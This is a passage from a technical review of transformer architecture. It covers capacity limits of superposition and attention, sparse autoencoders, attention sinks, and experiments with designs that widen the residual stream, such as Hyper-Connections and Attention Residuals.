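Errors also build up when one computation feeds another. Hänni and colleagues correct them by inserting layers that restore noisy features to clean values. With these layers, a network of width d can emulate a many-layered Boolean circuit of width about d^1.5 on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

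Adler and Shavit (2024) approached the problem from the other side and proved an upper limit, which Shi and colleagues restate with its conditions. Suppose that an architecture must be able to produce any ordering of a list of n pairwise ANDs, depending only on how its weights are set. There are n! possible orderings, so the weights have to contain about n log n bits to tell them apart. A network with a fixed number of layers has on the order of d² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n can't be larger than about

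d²/log d

At a width of 4,096, this limit is about 1.4 million features (using base-2 logarithms), times a constant that the theorem does not specify. The number of features a vector can store grows exponentially with d, so a vector can store far more features than the network can compute. The limit on computing comes from the components' weights, so adding layers would raise it without widening the stream. The theorem also assumes an architecture that must handle every ordering, and a network built for one task may be able to exceed the limit.

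Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to their limit. It gives exact answers when at most two features are active, and the resources it needs more than double with each additional active feature. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) points out that the network achieves this by applying a threshold after each stage. Both constructions need to remove interference during long computations in superposition, this one with thresholds and the other with error-correcting layers.

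Training doesn't necessarily find such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than if it had computed the ReLU perfectly for 50 features and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. A later study traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of the features in the task, and the advantage vanished when the researchers removed the mixing. In a third study, the training loss penalised large errors more heavily, and the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons and computed the ReLU for all 100, although imperfectly. So in this task, training produced shared computation only under some losses.

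*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) shows that overlapping token vectors also cause false matches between queries and keys in attention. To avoid them, a layer's total number of key dimensions has to grow roughly with the number of relations it stores divided by d. Splitting the same dimensions among more heads reduces the interference, even when each token has to find only one other token.

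### Sparse autoencoders

The calculations so far assume that we know the features and how many are active. In a trained model researchers have to estimate both, and their main tool is the sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns a vector h into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

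z = σ(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

Here σ is an activation function such as ReLU. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few non-zero entries in z. Each entry of z, called a latent, is a candidate feature, and the matching column of D is its candidate direction.

Sparse autoencoders have found millions of latents, many of which people can interpret. One trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million, of which about 12 million were ever active. These results fit superposition well, but the number of latents isn't a count of the model's features. Researchers choose that number in advance, and increasing it often splits one latent into several narrower ones. Sometimes a specific latent activates in place of a general one, so a latent for words beginning with L might not activate on "lion". Shi and colleagues also cite autoencoders that scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common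 tests, even though their directions barely moved from their random starting points.

The number of active features is just as uncertain. In one popular design, researchers fix how many latents may be active on each token, and in others they tune a penalty that has a similar effect. We therefore don't know which row of the table above describes a real model. The features may also differ in strength. Vompa reports that language model activations tend to have a few strong components and many weak ones, so a few features might be easy to read while many others are close to the noise.

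Autoencoders also leave part of each activation unexplained, which researchers call dark matter. It may contain noise, rare features that the autoencoder hasn't learned, or features that don't fit its assumptions. Vompa suggests that it could also contain features packed so densely that the model needs several layers to recover them. Standard autoencoders would miss these features because they read each latent in essentially one linear step.

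An autoencoder can also use latents to represent directions that barely affect the model's output. In one case described by Shi and colleagues, an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for a cluster around such a direction, which varied a lot, while an autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output used two.

### Features that don't fit the theory

Some features span more than one dimension. Language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles in two-dimensional subspaces, and editing these subspaces changes the model's answers to questions about dates. Shi and colleagues note that this interpretation is disputed, because several correlated one-dimensional features could also form a circle. Either way, a few curved features would each take up a few more dimensions, which makes little difference in a stream with thousands. Curved features would matter more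 if most features were curved, but nobody knows how common they are.

Features also aren't independent, although the random-direction calculation assumes they are. "Christmas" and "December" often occur together, so an overlap between them can help a model recognise both. The same overlap makes recognition harder when a text is about Christmas in July. Training can reduce the average error by letting related features overlap, but this makes errors on unusual combinations larger.

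Some tasks don't seem to require superposition. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, studied small one-layer transformers that forecast quantities such as electricity use and traffic. Replacing the activations inside the MLP block with an autoencoder's reconstruction barely affected the forecasts, and an autoencoder with eight times as many latents changed the error by only 0.214% on average. Amplifying the most active latents fivefold also had little effect. The larger autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately, so the activations may have had further structure that the forecasts didn't depend on. These models are very different from language models, and the study didn't examine their residual streams. The results still support the idea that superposition is a response to tasks with many sparse features and isn't a property of every transformer.

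### The tighter limit

Clean readout limits the whole vector at one position much more tightly than raw capacity does. At a width of 4,096, identifying which 100 of a million features are active takes about 2% of the raw storage, and Llama-3.1-8B can extract three times that much information from a single vector. But a set of one-step readers can recover only about 30 active features without mistakes. This limit applies to features that are active together, so a model can have millions of features as long as few are active on any one token.

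How often this limit affects a real model depends on how many features are active and how strong they are, and current methods can't measure either reliably. The limit is also more gradual than the bottleneck in the loudspeaker example. A thirty-first feature makes the first thirty slightly noisier rather than displacing one of them, and a neuron that reads only one feature can tolerate more noise than a reader that must recover the full list. If the J-space holds only a handful of concepts at a time, interference across the full width of the stream is unlikely to be the reason.

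## What can attention carry from one position to another?

Within one position, every later component has access to the whole residual vector. Between positions, attention heads are the only route, and each head passes on a much smaller vector than the one it reads. At position i, a head adds this to the stream:

oᵢ = W_O Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the normalised stream at position j, and αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j. The matrix W_V projects each xⱼ to a shorter value vector, and W_O maps the weighted average of these vectors back to full width. In a model of width 4,096 with 128-dimensional heads, the product W_O W_V has rank at most 128. The values therefore omit at least 3,968 of the 4,096 independent directions in the stream.

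Queries and keys only set the attention weights, so Elhage and colleagues analyse a head as two largely separate mechanisms, one that determines the source position and one that determines what the head copies from it.

### Fetching a fact

In the prompt "Marie Curie, whose work changed physics, was born in", an early attention head copies the first name into the position of "Curie". MLP neurons that respond to the full name then add some of what the model learned about her in training, such as her field, her prizes and the city of Warsaw. The model does this at "Curie" whether or not the text later mentions her birth.

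Earlier heads have copied information from "born" to "in", so the stream at "in" represents that a birthplace should come next. A later head computes a query from this stream that matches the key at "Curie", so it puts most of its attention weight on that position. Its value matrix picks out the direction for Warsaw, and its output matrix writes Warsaw into the stream at "in", along a direction that the unembedding reads. Information about Curie's field and prizes reaches "in" only if another head copies it. Real models divide this work among several heads, and some heads seem to relay J-space content in particular.

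*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) compares keys to roles and values to the things that fill them. The comparison holds best when different roles have nearly perpendicular keys and the head attends to few positions. Otherwise the head returns a blend of several values.

Long texts make blending more likely. Suppose "Curie" has a score of 6 and 20 other positions have a score of 0. The weight on "Curie" is e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or 95%. With 2,000 such positions, the weight falls to 17%, and returning it to 95% would take a score of about 10.5.

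A head computes the key and value at "Curie" once, and every later position can use them. So attention also broadcasts between positions, although each head sends only 128 numbers. Receiving is more restricted than sending, because the head averages the values from all positions into one vector of 128 numbers. A layer with 32 such heads can deliver 4,096 numbers to one position, as many as the stream has, but copying that much from "Curie" would take every head in the layer.

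### Choosing the right position

A head can only copy the right value if its queries and keys pick out the right position, and this has a capacity limit of its own. Adler represents the relations that a layer has to recognise as arrows between m items, for instance from each country to its capital. To recognise any set of m′ arrows among items stored in d dimensions, the layer's heads together need a number of key dimensions of at least

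D_K ≥ c · (m′/d) · log(m²/m′)

where c is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. For a million relations among 50,000 tokens at a width of 4,096, the formula gives about 2,800 dimensions times c (with base-2 logarithms). A layer with 32 heads of 128 dimensions has 4,096.

Adler's construction needs fewer dimensions when it splits the items among many heads. When each item has only one partner, a single head needs about m²/d² · log m dimensions, because the overlaps among all m items add noise to every match. If each head handles only d of the items, the total falls to about m/d · log m. With m = 50,000 tokens and a width of d = 4,096, that is about 12 times fewer dimensions.

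Adler tested this by training single layers to find each item's partner among 16 items. The smallest sufficient number of key dimensions was close to 1.19 · m log m / d, and a single head often failed at sizes where several small heads succeeded. Several heads also did better in a full transformer layer with frozen GPT-2 embeddings. The experiments cover only one layer, and the theory limits which positions a head can attend to, not how much it can copy from them.

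### Depth and position

Information in a transformer can move up through the layers at one position, or across from one position to a later one. It can't move to an earlier layer or an earlier position while the model processes a token. If an MLP block in layer 20 adds "Warsaw" at the position of "Curie", only attention heads in layer 21 and above can carry it to later positions. A fact that first becomes available in the last layer can't reach another position.

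The model can get around this by generating text. Once it has written "Warsaw", the word enters the first layer at a new position and every layer can use it. But this route carries very little information, since a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 holds at most 17 bits.

### A growing cache and a fixed state

The last position's heads can read the key-value cache in every layer, so that position doesn't have to hold the whole text. For each token, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads of 128 dimensions per layer stores a key and a value for every head. That comes to 262,144 numbers, 64 times the size of one residual vector of width 4,096. Many current models store less by sharing keys and values among heads, but their caches still grow with every token.

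Recurrent models such as Mamba update a state of fixed size as they read, and so does linear attention. Linear attention drops the exponential from the softmax, so a head can add each new key and value to a running total instead of storing them separately. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the size of this total at d² + d numbers for a head of dimension d. For a 128-dimensional head, that is 16,512 numbers. An ordinary head of the same dimension stores 256 numbers per token, so its memory is larger from the 65th token on.

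*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of memory as channels from the text to the prediction. A model can't recover more bits about the text than its memory contains. In a list of 100,000 names with random four-digit codes, the codes alone hold about 1.3 million bits, so a smaller fixed state must lose some of that information. In one of the paper's tests, a recurrent model with a state of 64 numbers failed at exact retrieval 99.4% of the time. Adding one attention layer reduced the error to zero, but the layer also added memory, so the two models didn't have equal resources.

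A larger memory is useful only if the heads can distinguish its entries. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) studies an idealised transformer that works at any input length. Under certain conditions on how it represents position, C log N bits about the first half of a text of length 2N are enough to compute every activation in the second half. C depends on the model but not on N. The transformer's queries and keys fall into a fixed number of groups, however long the text is, so it can't check whether the second half of an arbitrary text repeats the first exactly, even though it has stored keys and values for every token.

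### Combining two facts in one layer

Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of n people, then the profession of each of n people, and asks for the profession of John's mother. The answer is f(g(John)), the composition of a function g that gives a person's mother and a function f that gives a person's profession. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) prove in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* that a single attention layer can't reliably compute this composition when n is large. In their version, f can take n different values, and the answer has to appear at the position of "John".

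The layer can be modeled as a conversation among three people. Faye knows everyone's profession, Grace knows who everyone's mother is, and Xavier has to give the answer. Faye and Grace may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. All three know that the question is about John, but Faye doesn't know who his mother is.

An attention layer fits this description because a head's output is a ratio of two sums over positions. Faye can compute her part of both sums, which consists of one vector of d numbers for the numerator and one number for the denominator. With H heads and p bits per number, she sends

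H(d + 1)p bits

Because Faye doesn't know whose profession Xavier needs, her message has to cover everybody's. There are nⁿ possible functions f, so naming one takes n log₂ n bits. If she sends fewer, at least two different functions produce the same message. Xavier will then get the answer wrong for one of them whenever John's mother is a person on whom the two functions differ. For randomly chosen functions, the layer's error rate is at least

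(n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p) / (3n log₂ n)

With 32 heads, 128 dimensions per head and 16-bit numbers, Faye's message is 66,048 bits long. The theorem starts to apply at about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people, specifying f takes about 132,900 bits, so the layer must be wrong at least 17% of the time.

Of the 66,048 bits, 65,536 come from the heads' outputs. Storing one residual vector of width 4,096 also takes 65,536 bits. The limit therefore applies to how much one layer can deliver to one position, regardless of the size of the cache. More heads, wider heads or more precise numbers would raise the limit in proportion.

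The theorem also covers some simple lookups. A prompt might give a long list of people's birthplaces and end with "where was Einstein born?", with the answer required at the question mark. In a one-layer model, the query at that position can't depend on "Einstein", because no earlier layer has copied the name there. The head would again have to carry the whole list to that position.

Peng and colleagues point out that the proof lets Grace encode what she knows in any way, whereas in a real layer her message consists only of weighted sums. The bound is therefore conservative, and a real layer may fail at much smaller n. A second layer removes this particular obstacle. The first layer can copy the name of John's mother to the position of "John", and the second can use it in a query for her profession. A single layer cannot use the result of one lookup to form another query.

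### Longer chains

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extend the argument to any fixed number of layers, L. A model with L layers can't solve a certain task that chains L functions if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt in tokens. A model with L + 1 layers can solve it with very few heads and dimensions. The prompt lists the functions in the reverse of the order in which the model has to apply them, and the query comes last. Positions that hold the later functions therefore can't see which entries the answer will depend on. If every position could attend in both directions, about log L layers would be enough.

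For two layers the exponent is 1/256. With Hdp at 65,536 bits, the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens, so it doesn't predict failure on any real prompt. But it proves, without unproven assumptions, that a small increase in width can't always make up for a missing layer. Chen and colleagues also show that a single layer can solve the task if the model writes out each intermediate result, which gives the next step a new query. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) uses the same communication model to bound the width of constant-depth transformers on another task, the iterated index function.

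Fixed-state layers are a poor substitute for full attention in these chains. Hybrid models combine the two kinds of layer to save memory. Ye and colleagues prove that for L = 2, one full attention layer followed by 4,096 linear attention layers still fails on long enough prompts, whereas three full attention layers succeed. The exponent here is even smaller, so this result also concerns what is possible in principle.

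Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs*, prove a similar limit for state-space models, the family of recurrent models that includes Mamba. To chain L + 3 functions on N items, a model with L layers needs

d²p ≥ c · N/L³

where d is the size of the state, p is the number of bits per entry and c is a constant. The prompt in this task gives the starting item first and then the functions in the order of use. A person could solve it by remembering only the current item, which takes log₂ N bits.

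So lack of memory can't be the whole explanation. Each of these layers updates its state linearly, apart from an added constant, with coefficients that depend only on the layer's input, so it can't use its current state to decide which table entry to look up. If the model may write a token after each token it reads, the result can feed back into the input, and one layer is enough. If it reasons only after reading the whole prompt, the limit remains.

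### The last position

The text can affect the model's next-token prediction only through the final vector at the last position. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) showed that some differences between texts can disappear before reaching that vector.

Averaging in an attention head can make a difference between inputs so small that limited numerical precision erases it. For example, if a head attends equally to one 0 and k ones, its output is k/(k + 1), and adding another 1 changes the output by only 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)). Many language models use a 16-bit format called bf16, which can represent only multiples of 1/256 between 0.5 and 1. In this format, 18 ones and 19 ones both give 243/256, so no later component can use this output to tell the two cases apart. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the first such collision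 comes after more than 4,000 ones.

Barbero and colleagues prove that if two texts differ only in whether the last token is repeated once more, their final vectors become arbitrarily close as the texts get longer, provided that information about position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the vectors for two strings of ones, one a digit longer than the other, was near the limit of numerical precision after about 50 digits. More varied digits delayed the effect. When the model had to copy a long string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

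They also tested Gemini 1.5, a leading model at the time. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the string reached around 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first. On counting tasks, it often answered "100" whatever the true number was. These failures fit the theory, but the tests recorded only Gemini's answers, so they don't show that its final vectors had become too similar to tell apart.

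To explain the advantage of early tokens, Barbero and colleagues count the routes from each token to the final vector. At each layer, information can stay at its position or move to a later one. In a 32-layer model, a token ten places before the last has about 1.1 billion routes to the final vector, while the last token has only one. Their bound on a token's influence adds up all its routes:

‖∂yₙ/∂xᵢ‖ ≤ C · Σ (over routes) Π (over layers) ᾱ

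Here xᵢ is the starting vector of token i, yₙ is the final vector at the last position, and C is a constant. For each step, ᾱ is the attention weight divided by a normalisation constant, plus 1 if the information stays at the same position.

Early tokens have more routes, but they have more influence only if the weights along those routes are large enough. The derivation also treats attention weights as independent of the input, although the main purpose of attention is to choose weights based on the input. Since the formula is an upper bound, a large value doesn't guarantee that information survives. The formula plausibly explains why models often retrieve facts near the start of a text better than facts in the middle, but it can't show that a particular fact is lost.

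### Attention to the first token

Attention weights must add up to one, so a head can't give every position a weight of zero. Many heads instead put most of their weight on the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that in the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average is 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one. These models therefore move much less between positions at any moment than their number of heads suggests.

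One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the first token, which has the smallest value vector, so the head adds almost nothing to the stream. Barbero and colleagues argue that such attention sinks protect the model from over-mixing. If every head in every layer averaged over many positions, the streams at different positions would become more alike, and a small change to one word would spread through the whole text.

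One experiment replaced a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" with "best". The change affected the other positions much more when the prompt had no beginning marker. But removing the marker also gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input, so the test can't isolate the effect of mixing information between positions. In small models that were always trained with the marker, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

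Better evidence comes from small models trained on texts of different lengths. Attention sinks hardly formed with contexts of 128 tokens and became common with longer ones, although all the models reached similar losses. This fits the idea that longer texts create more need to limit mixing. Models trained without a start marker in the first position used whatever token came first as the sink. Designers can also restrict the flow of information between positions, for instance by adding a training penalty on the messages that attention carries.

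*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In the task it studies, a layer must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. A single softmax layer can bring its error close to zero only if it puts nearly all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position. With a ReLU in place of the softmax, the weights no longer have to add up to one, and a layer can solve the task exactly without a sink. The need for a sink therefore comes from the way each head normalises its weights, and would remain with a wider stream or more precise numbers.

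A head can avoid over-mixing by attending either to the first token or to its own position, so over-mixing alone doesn't explain why heads prefer the first token. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) find that more even attention made streams more alike in most heads of the trained models they measured. They show that it doesn't have to, because the residual connection and the value and output matrices can counteract it. They also find heads that attend to their own position, but prove that a sink needs smaller weights in a wide range of conditions. Training usually penalises large weights, which would favour sinks.

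Attention sinks may form differently in different models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the components that produce them in GPT-2 and notes that other models have sinks without one or another of these components.

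## Does widening the stream improve the model?

If the width of the residual stream limits a language model, a wider stream should improve it even when the rest of the model and the training budget stay the same. Widening the stream of an ordinary transformer doesn't test this, because it also enlarges every layer, and any improvement could come from the larger layers. Mak and Flanigan calculate that doubling the stream of a model shaped like GPT-2 medium doubles its parameters and increases its FLOPs (arithmetic operations) by about 94%.

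Several newer designs get around this, and most improved the model in their developers' tests. But they also change how layers access the stream and how easily the model trains, so a gain doesn't prove that the old stream was too small.

### A matrix instead of a vector

Mak and Flanigan's Residual Matrix Transformer replaces the vector at each position with an outer-product memory, an idea from the 1970s. The memory is a matrix M. To store a vector x under a key q, a component adds the product of the two to the matrix, which is therefore a sum of everything stored so far:

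M = Σₚ qₚxₚᵀ

To retrieve something, a component multiplies the matrix by a key r:

rᵀM = Σₚ (r · qₚ) xₚᵀ

If the stored keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, reading with q₁ returns exactly x₁. If the keys overlap, the result also contains some of the other vectors. Unlike the keys in attention, these keys are fixed weights that the model learns in training.

The matrix has one row for each entry of a key and one column for each entry of a stored vector. Adding rows lengthens the keys but not the stored vectors, so the heads and MLP blocks do the same computation as before. Doubling the stream this way adds less than 1% to the model's parameters and FLOPs.

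In the largest comparison, a transformer with 405 million parameters reached a training loss of 3.03 after 6 billion tokens. A Residual Matrix Transformer with a stream four times as large reached the same loss with 58% fewer FLOPs, 41% fewer training tokens and 25% fewer parameters. Its training took 4% longer, because each step lasted 7.2 seconds instead of 4.1. It has fewer parameters because it replaces the heads' weight matrices with short keys, so the two models differ in more than stream width.

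A second experiment isolates width better. Mak and Flanigan trained six models the size of GPT-2 small that differed only in the width of the stream, from 384 to 4,096 numbers. Their parameters and FLOPs differed by less than 1%, and the loss on held-out text fell with every increase in width. The model with 4,096 numbers needed 25% fewer tokens to match the final loss of the model with 768, GPT-2 small's usual width. The matrix format made almost no difference by itself, since at equal width the model using it had a training loss of 3.42 and GPT-2 had 3.43.

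This is good evidence that width limits small language models. But the number of rows also appears in the formulas for how signals and gradients scale at the start of training, so widening the matrix may have changed how easily the models trained.

### Several parallel streams

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, took a different approach and gave each position n streams of the usual width. The streams start as identical copies. If X is a table with one stream per row, a layer F updates it as follows:

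X′ = AX + wF(rX)

The n numbers in r combine the streams into a single vector of ordinary width, the layer's input. The n numbers in w determine how strongly the layer writes to each stream, and the n × n matrix A mixes the streams with one another. In the main version, the model adjusts these weights for every token. Using four streams adds only 0.03% to the size of a model with about a billion parameters.

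Zhu and colleagues tested the design on OLMo, an open language model, with 500 billion training tokens:

| One-billion-parameter model | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary stream | 2.811 |
| Hyper-Connections, 1 stream | 2.819 |
| Hyper-Connections, 2 streams | 2.802 |
| Hyper-Connections, 4 streams | 2.781 |
| Hyper-Connections, 8 streams | 2.778 |
| AltUp, double width | 2.827 |

AltUp, an earlier method, widens the stream but passes only part of it to each layer. It did better than the ordinary model early in training but worse by the end, so extra storage doesn't help unless layers use it well. When Zhu and colleagues fixed the reading and mixing weights of the four-stream model at their starting values, its loss rose from 2.781 to 2.802, which eliminated most of the gain.

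In a model with seven billion parameters, using four streams lowered the loss from 2.581 to 2.559 and raised the average benchmark score from 70.1% to 71.0%. The gain was larger in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. That model trained 1.8 times as fast as its counterpart with an ordinary residual stream.

These gains are small compared with those from a larger model. Liu and colleagues' scaling rule implies that quadrupling the width cuts the size-dependent part of the loss by about 72%. In the OLMo experiments, the loss fell by 0.23 between one and seven billion parameters, so this part must be at least 0.23 for the smaller model. If the stream's storage were the whole reason for the rule, four streams should have lowered the loss by at least 0.16, but they lowered it by 0.03. Most of the benefit of a wider transformer therefore seems to come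 from something other than storage, such as its larger layers. With Hyper-Connections, each layer also still reads a single vector of the original width, which may limit the model.

The mixing matrix, A, can make training unstable in large models. Old content passes through one such matrix per layer, so small amplifications multiply. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, found that in a 27-billion-parameter model the combined matrices could amplify a signal about 3,000 times, and the loss jumped partway through training. Their remedy, manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections, requires every entry of A to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can't amplify them. In practice the model meets the constraint only approximately, and the largest amplification was about 1.6 times.

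The constrained model's final loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's. It scored 51.0% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 43.8% for the ordinary model, and 63.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 59.0%. Training took 6.7% longer. DeepSeek, the Chinese company where Xie and colleagues work, has since used the design with four streams in its V4-Pro and V4-Flash models, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka.

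The role of the extra streams is less clear. When Xie and colleagues added the parts of unconstrained Hyper-Connections one at a time, the mixing matrix alone gave 0.022 of the 0.027 improvement. Yet *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports that the constrained version learns mixing matrices close to the identity, which leave each stream almost unchanged. The two results are compatible because an unconstrained matrix can also shrink or enlarge old content, which may have been its main use. *cmHC* (2026) argues that too little mixing is harmful because the streams stay separate, and too much because they become alike.

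### Dilution and Attention Residuals

As the vector in an ordinary residual stream grows longer with depth, normalisation makes its earlier contents relatively smaller. This is called dilution, and it means later layers have to write larger vectors to have the same effect.

Suppose each write is at right angles to the existing stream and half as long as the stream that results from adding it. The stream then grows by 15% with every write. After ten more writes, it is 4.2 times as long, and the first write's length has fallen from half of the stream's length to 12%. Real streams grow more slowly. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes the growth as roughly proportional to the number of layers, and reports that deeper blocks in an ordinary model wrote larger outputs.

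Widening the stream doesn't fix dilution, because a message's share depends on the lengths of the vectors, not their number of dimensions. Dilution doesn't necessarily destroy information, since a later layer can compensate with larger reading weights. Access may be the harder problem. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that the output of layer 3 is still in the sum at layer 30, but layer 30 can't read it separately.

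Attention Residuals, developed by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, make that choice possible. The model keeps the earlier outputs apart, and the input to layer ℓ is a weighted average of them:

hₗ = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ is proportional to exp(uₗ · norm(vᵢ))

The vector v₀ is the token embedding, and every other vᵢ is the output of an earlier attention or MLP layer. The vector uₗ is a learned query for layer ℓ, and the weights αᵢ add up to one. This is attention across layers instead of positions. The query is the same for every token, but the weights vary because the outputs do. A version that uses fewer computing resources splits the layers into about eight blocks and adds up the outputs within each block. Each layer then receives a weighted sum of the block totals.

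In models with 194 to 528 million active parameters, the version that needs fewer resources matched an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. The Kimi Team also trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The method raised its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 36.9% to 44.4%, and its MMLU score from 73.5% to 74.6%.

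Attention Residuals let each layer choose which earlier outputs to read, but they also require the model to store many vectors per position instead of one. The Kimi Team's experiments with a smaller model help separate the two effects. The ordinary model had a loss of 1.766, and full Attention Residuals lowered it to 1.737. DenseFormer, an earlier design, also gives each layer all previous outputs but combines them with fixed weights. Its loss was 1.767, so access to more vectors brought it no gain. When layers could choose only among the last eight outputs and the embedding, the loss was 1.764, which suggests that the benefit comes from reading distant layers.

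Token-dependent choice explains only part of the improvement, though. A version of Attention Residuals with fixed weights reached 1.749, achieving more than half of the full improvement. It differs from DenseFormer only in the details of how it combines the outputs, and those details mattered more than token-dependent weights did.

The learned weights are also evidence about broadcast, because the token embedding kept some weight throughout the model, even though most layers relied mainly on the layer just before them. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Hyper-Connections, where most later layers used the outputs of a few of the earliest layers. Both results agree with the evidence from GPT-2's weights that unusually many components read the token embeddings.

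Selective access may reduce the need for width. When the Kimi Team varied the shape of a model at fixed compute, the best model was narrower and deeper with Attention Residuals than with an ordinary stream. Its ratio of width to number of transformer blocks was 45, compared with about 60.

An independent test found no benefit from either design. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters under one shared recipe and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. The ordinary model scored 48.3%, Hyper-Connections 46.3% and Attention Residuals 42.2%. At three billion parameters, training with Hyper-Connections failed. But Zhao and colleagues used a simplified version of Hyper-Connections that lacked the original mixing of streams at each layer's input, and they didn't tune the training for each design.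 Their results are evidence against treating either design as a reliable improvement, but only weak evidence on whether an ordinary stream is too narrow.

### When the task needs more room

*Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, from September 2026, found a much larger effect in image generation. A diffusion model generates an image by gradually removing noise. In training it receives a mixture of a clean image x and random noise ε:

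xₜ = tx + (1 − t)ε

Here t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. The model can learn to predict either the clean image x or the velocity, v = x − ε, which points from the noise to the image. Either prediction can be converted into the other, because v = (x − xₜ)/(1 − t).

Predicting velocity takes up much more of the stream than predicting the clean image. The study's models process an image in patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each described by 768 numbers. Clean patches are fairly predictable, so 8 of the 768 possible directions account for 90% of their variation. Velocity needs 668 directions to reach the same share, because it includes noise, which varies in all of them. A model that predicts velocity therefore has to carry the noise through every layer to the output, while one that predicts the clean image can discard it, since the conversion formula brings the noisy input back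 in afterwards.

The study replaced the single stream with four constrained streams and left the parameters and compute almost unchanged. It measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models. FID fell from 139.8 to 25.4 when the model predicted velocity, but only from 10.2 to 9.8 when it predicted the clean image.

Two further experiments support the explanation. The first transformed the patches so that clean images varied equally in all directions, without losing any information. FID for the clean target rose from 10.2 to 133, so a target can be hard to predict without containing any noise. The second let the noise bypass the stream by giving the velocity model a direct connection from input to output, scaled by one learned number. Its FID fell to 10.0 without any extra streams.

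How the streams were organised also mattered. Assigning each of the four streams its own quarter of the patch reduced FID from 25.4 to 13.2 at the same total width. Switching to fixed reading and writing weights, with no mixing between streams, reduced it further to 11.5, so mixing is evidently unnecessary when each stream has a separate role.

A model usually doesn't need to reproduce its whole input to predict the next token, so language modelling is probably closer to predicting the clean target than to predicting the velocity. That would help explain why extra streams bring only modest gains in language models.

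### More room or easier training?

These designs might help mainly because they make deep models easier to train. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) directly supports this. Multiplying every write by 0.1 in versions of GPT-2 slowed the stream's growth, stabilised training and improved performance without adding storage. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) likewise reports that a gated residual connection made sudden jumps in the gradient rarer and smaller.

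The new designs have similar side effects on training. In the Kimi Team's ordinary model, the earliest layers received disproportionately large gradients, and Attention Residuals spread the gradients more evenly. Zhu and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model had frequent jumps in its loss with an ordinary stream and none with Hyper-Connections.

However, smoother training can't explain all of the improvement. At 27 billion parameters, unconstrained Hyper-Connections trained less stably than the ordinary model but still beat it on all eight benchmarks that Xie and colleagues reported. The constrained version reached a lower loss than the ordinary model, even though its gradients were about as large. The diffusion results are also hard to attribute to smoother training alone, because the same four streams helped greatly with one target and barely with the other.

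The one-stream version of Hyper-Connections, a useful control, could adjust the strength of every read and write but had no extra storage. It did slightly worse than the ordinary model. This suggests that wider streams help by adding capacity, but the evidence is not decisive. Zhu and colleagues argue that a single stream forces a trade-off between vanishing gradients and layers that do nearly the same thing, and a second stream could also help by removing it.

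A stricter test would compare a widened model with an ordinary one that has scaled-down writes and is tuned just as carefully. If the two performed equally well, the extra room would be unnecessary. Researchers could also compress the state of a trained four-stream model to the width of one stream between layers and measure how much performance drops. A small drop would suggest that the extra streams had mainly helped during training, while a large drop would show that the trained model used the extra space.

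Of the experiments on language models, the width experiment with the Residual Matrix Transformer comes closest to isolating the effect of the stream's capacity. Its models were only the size of GPT-2 small, so it doesn't show whether width still limits a model whose stream is ten times wider.

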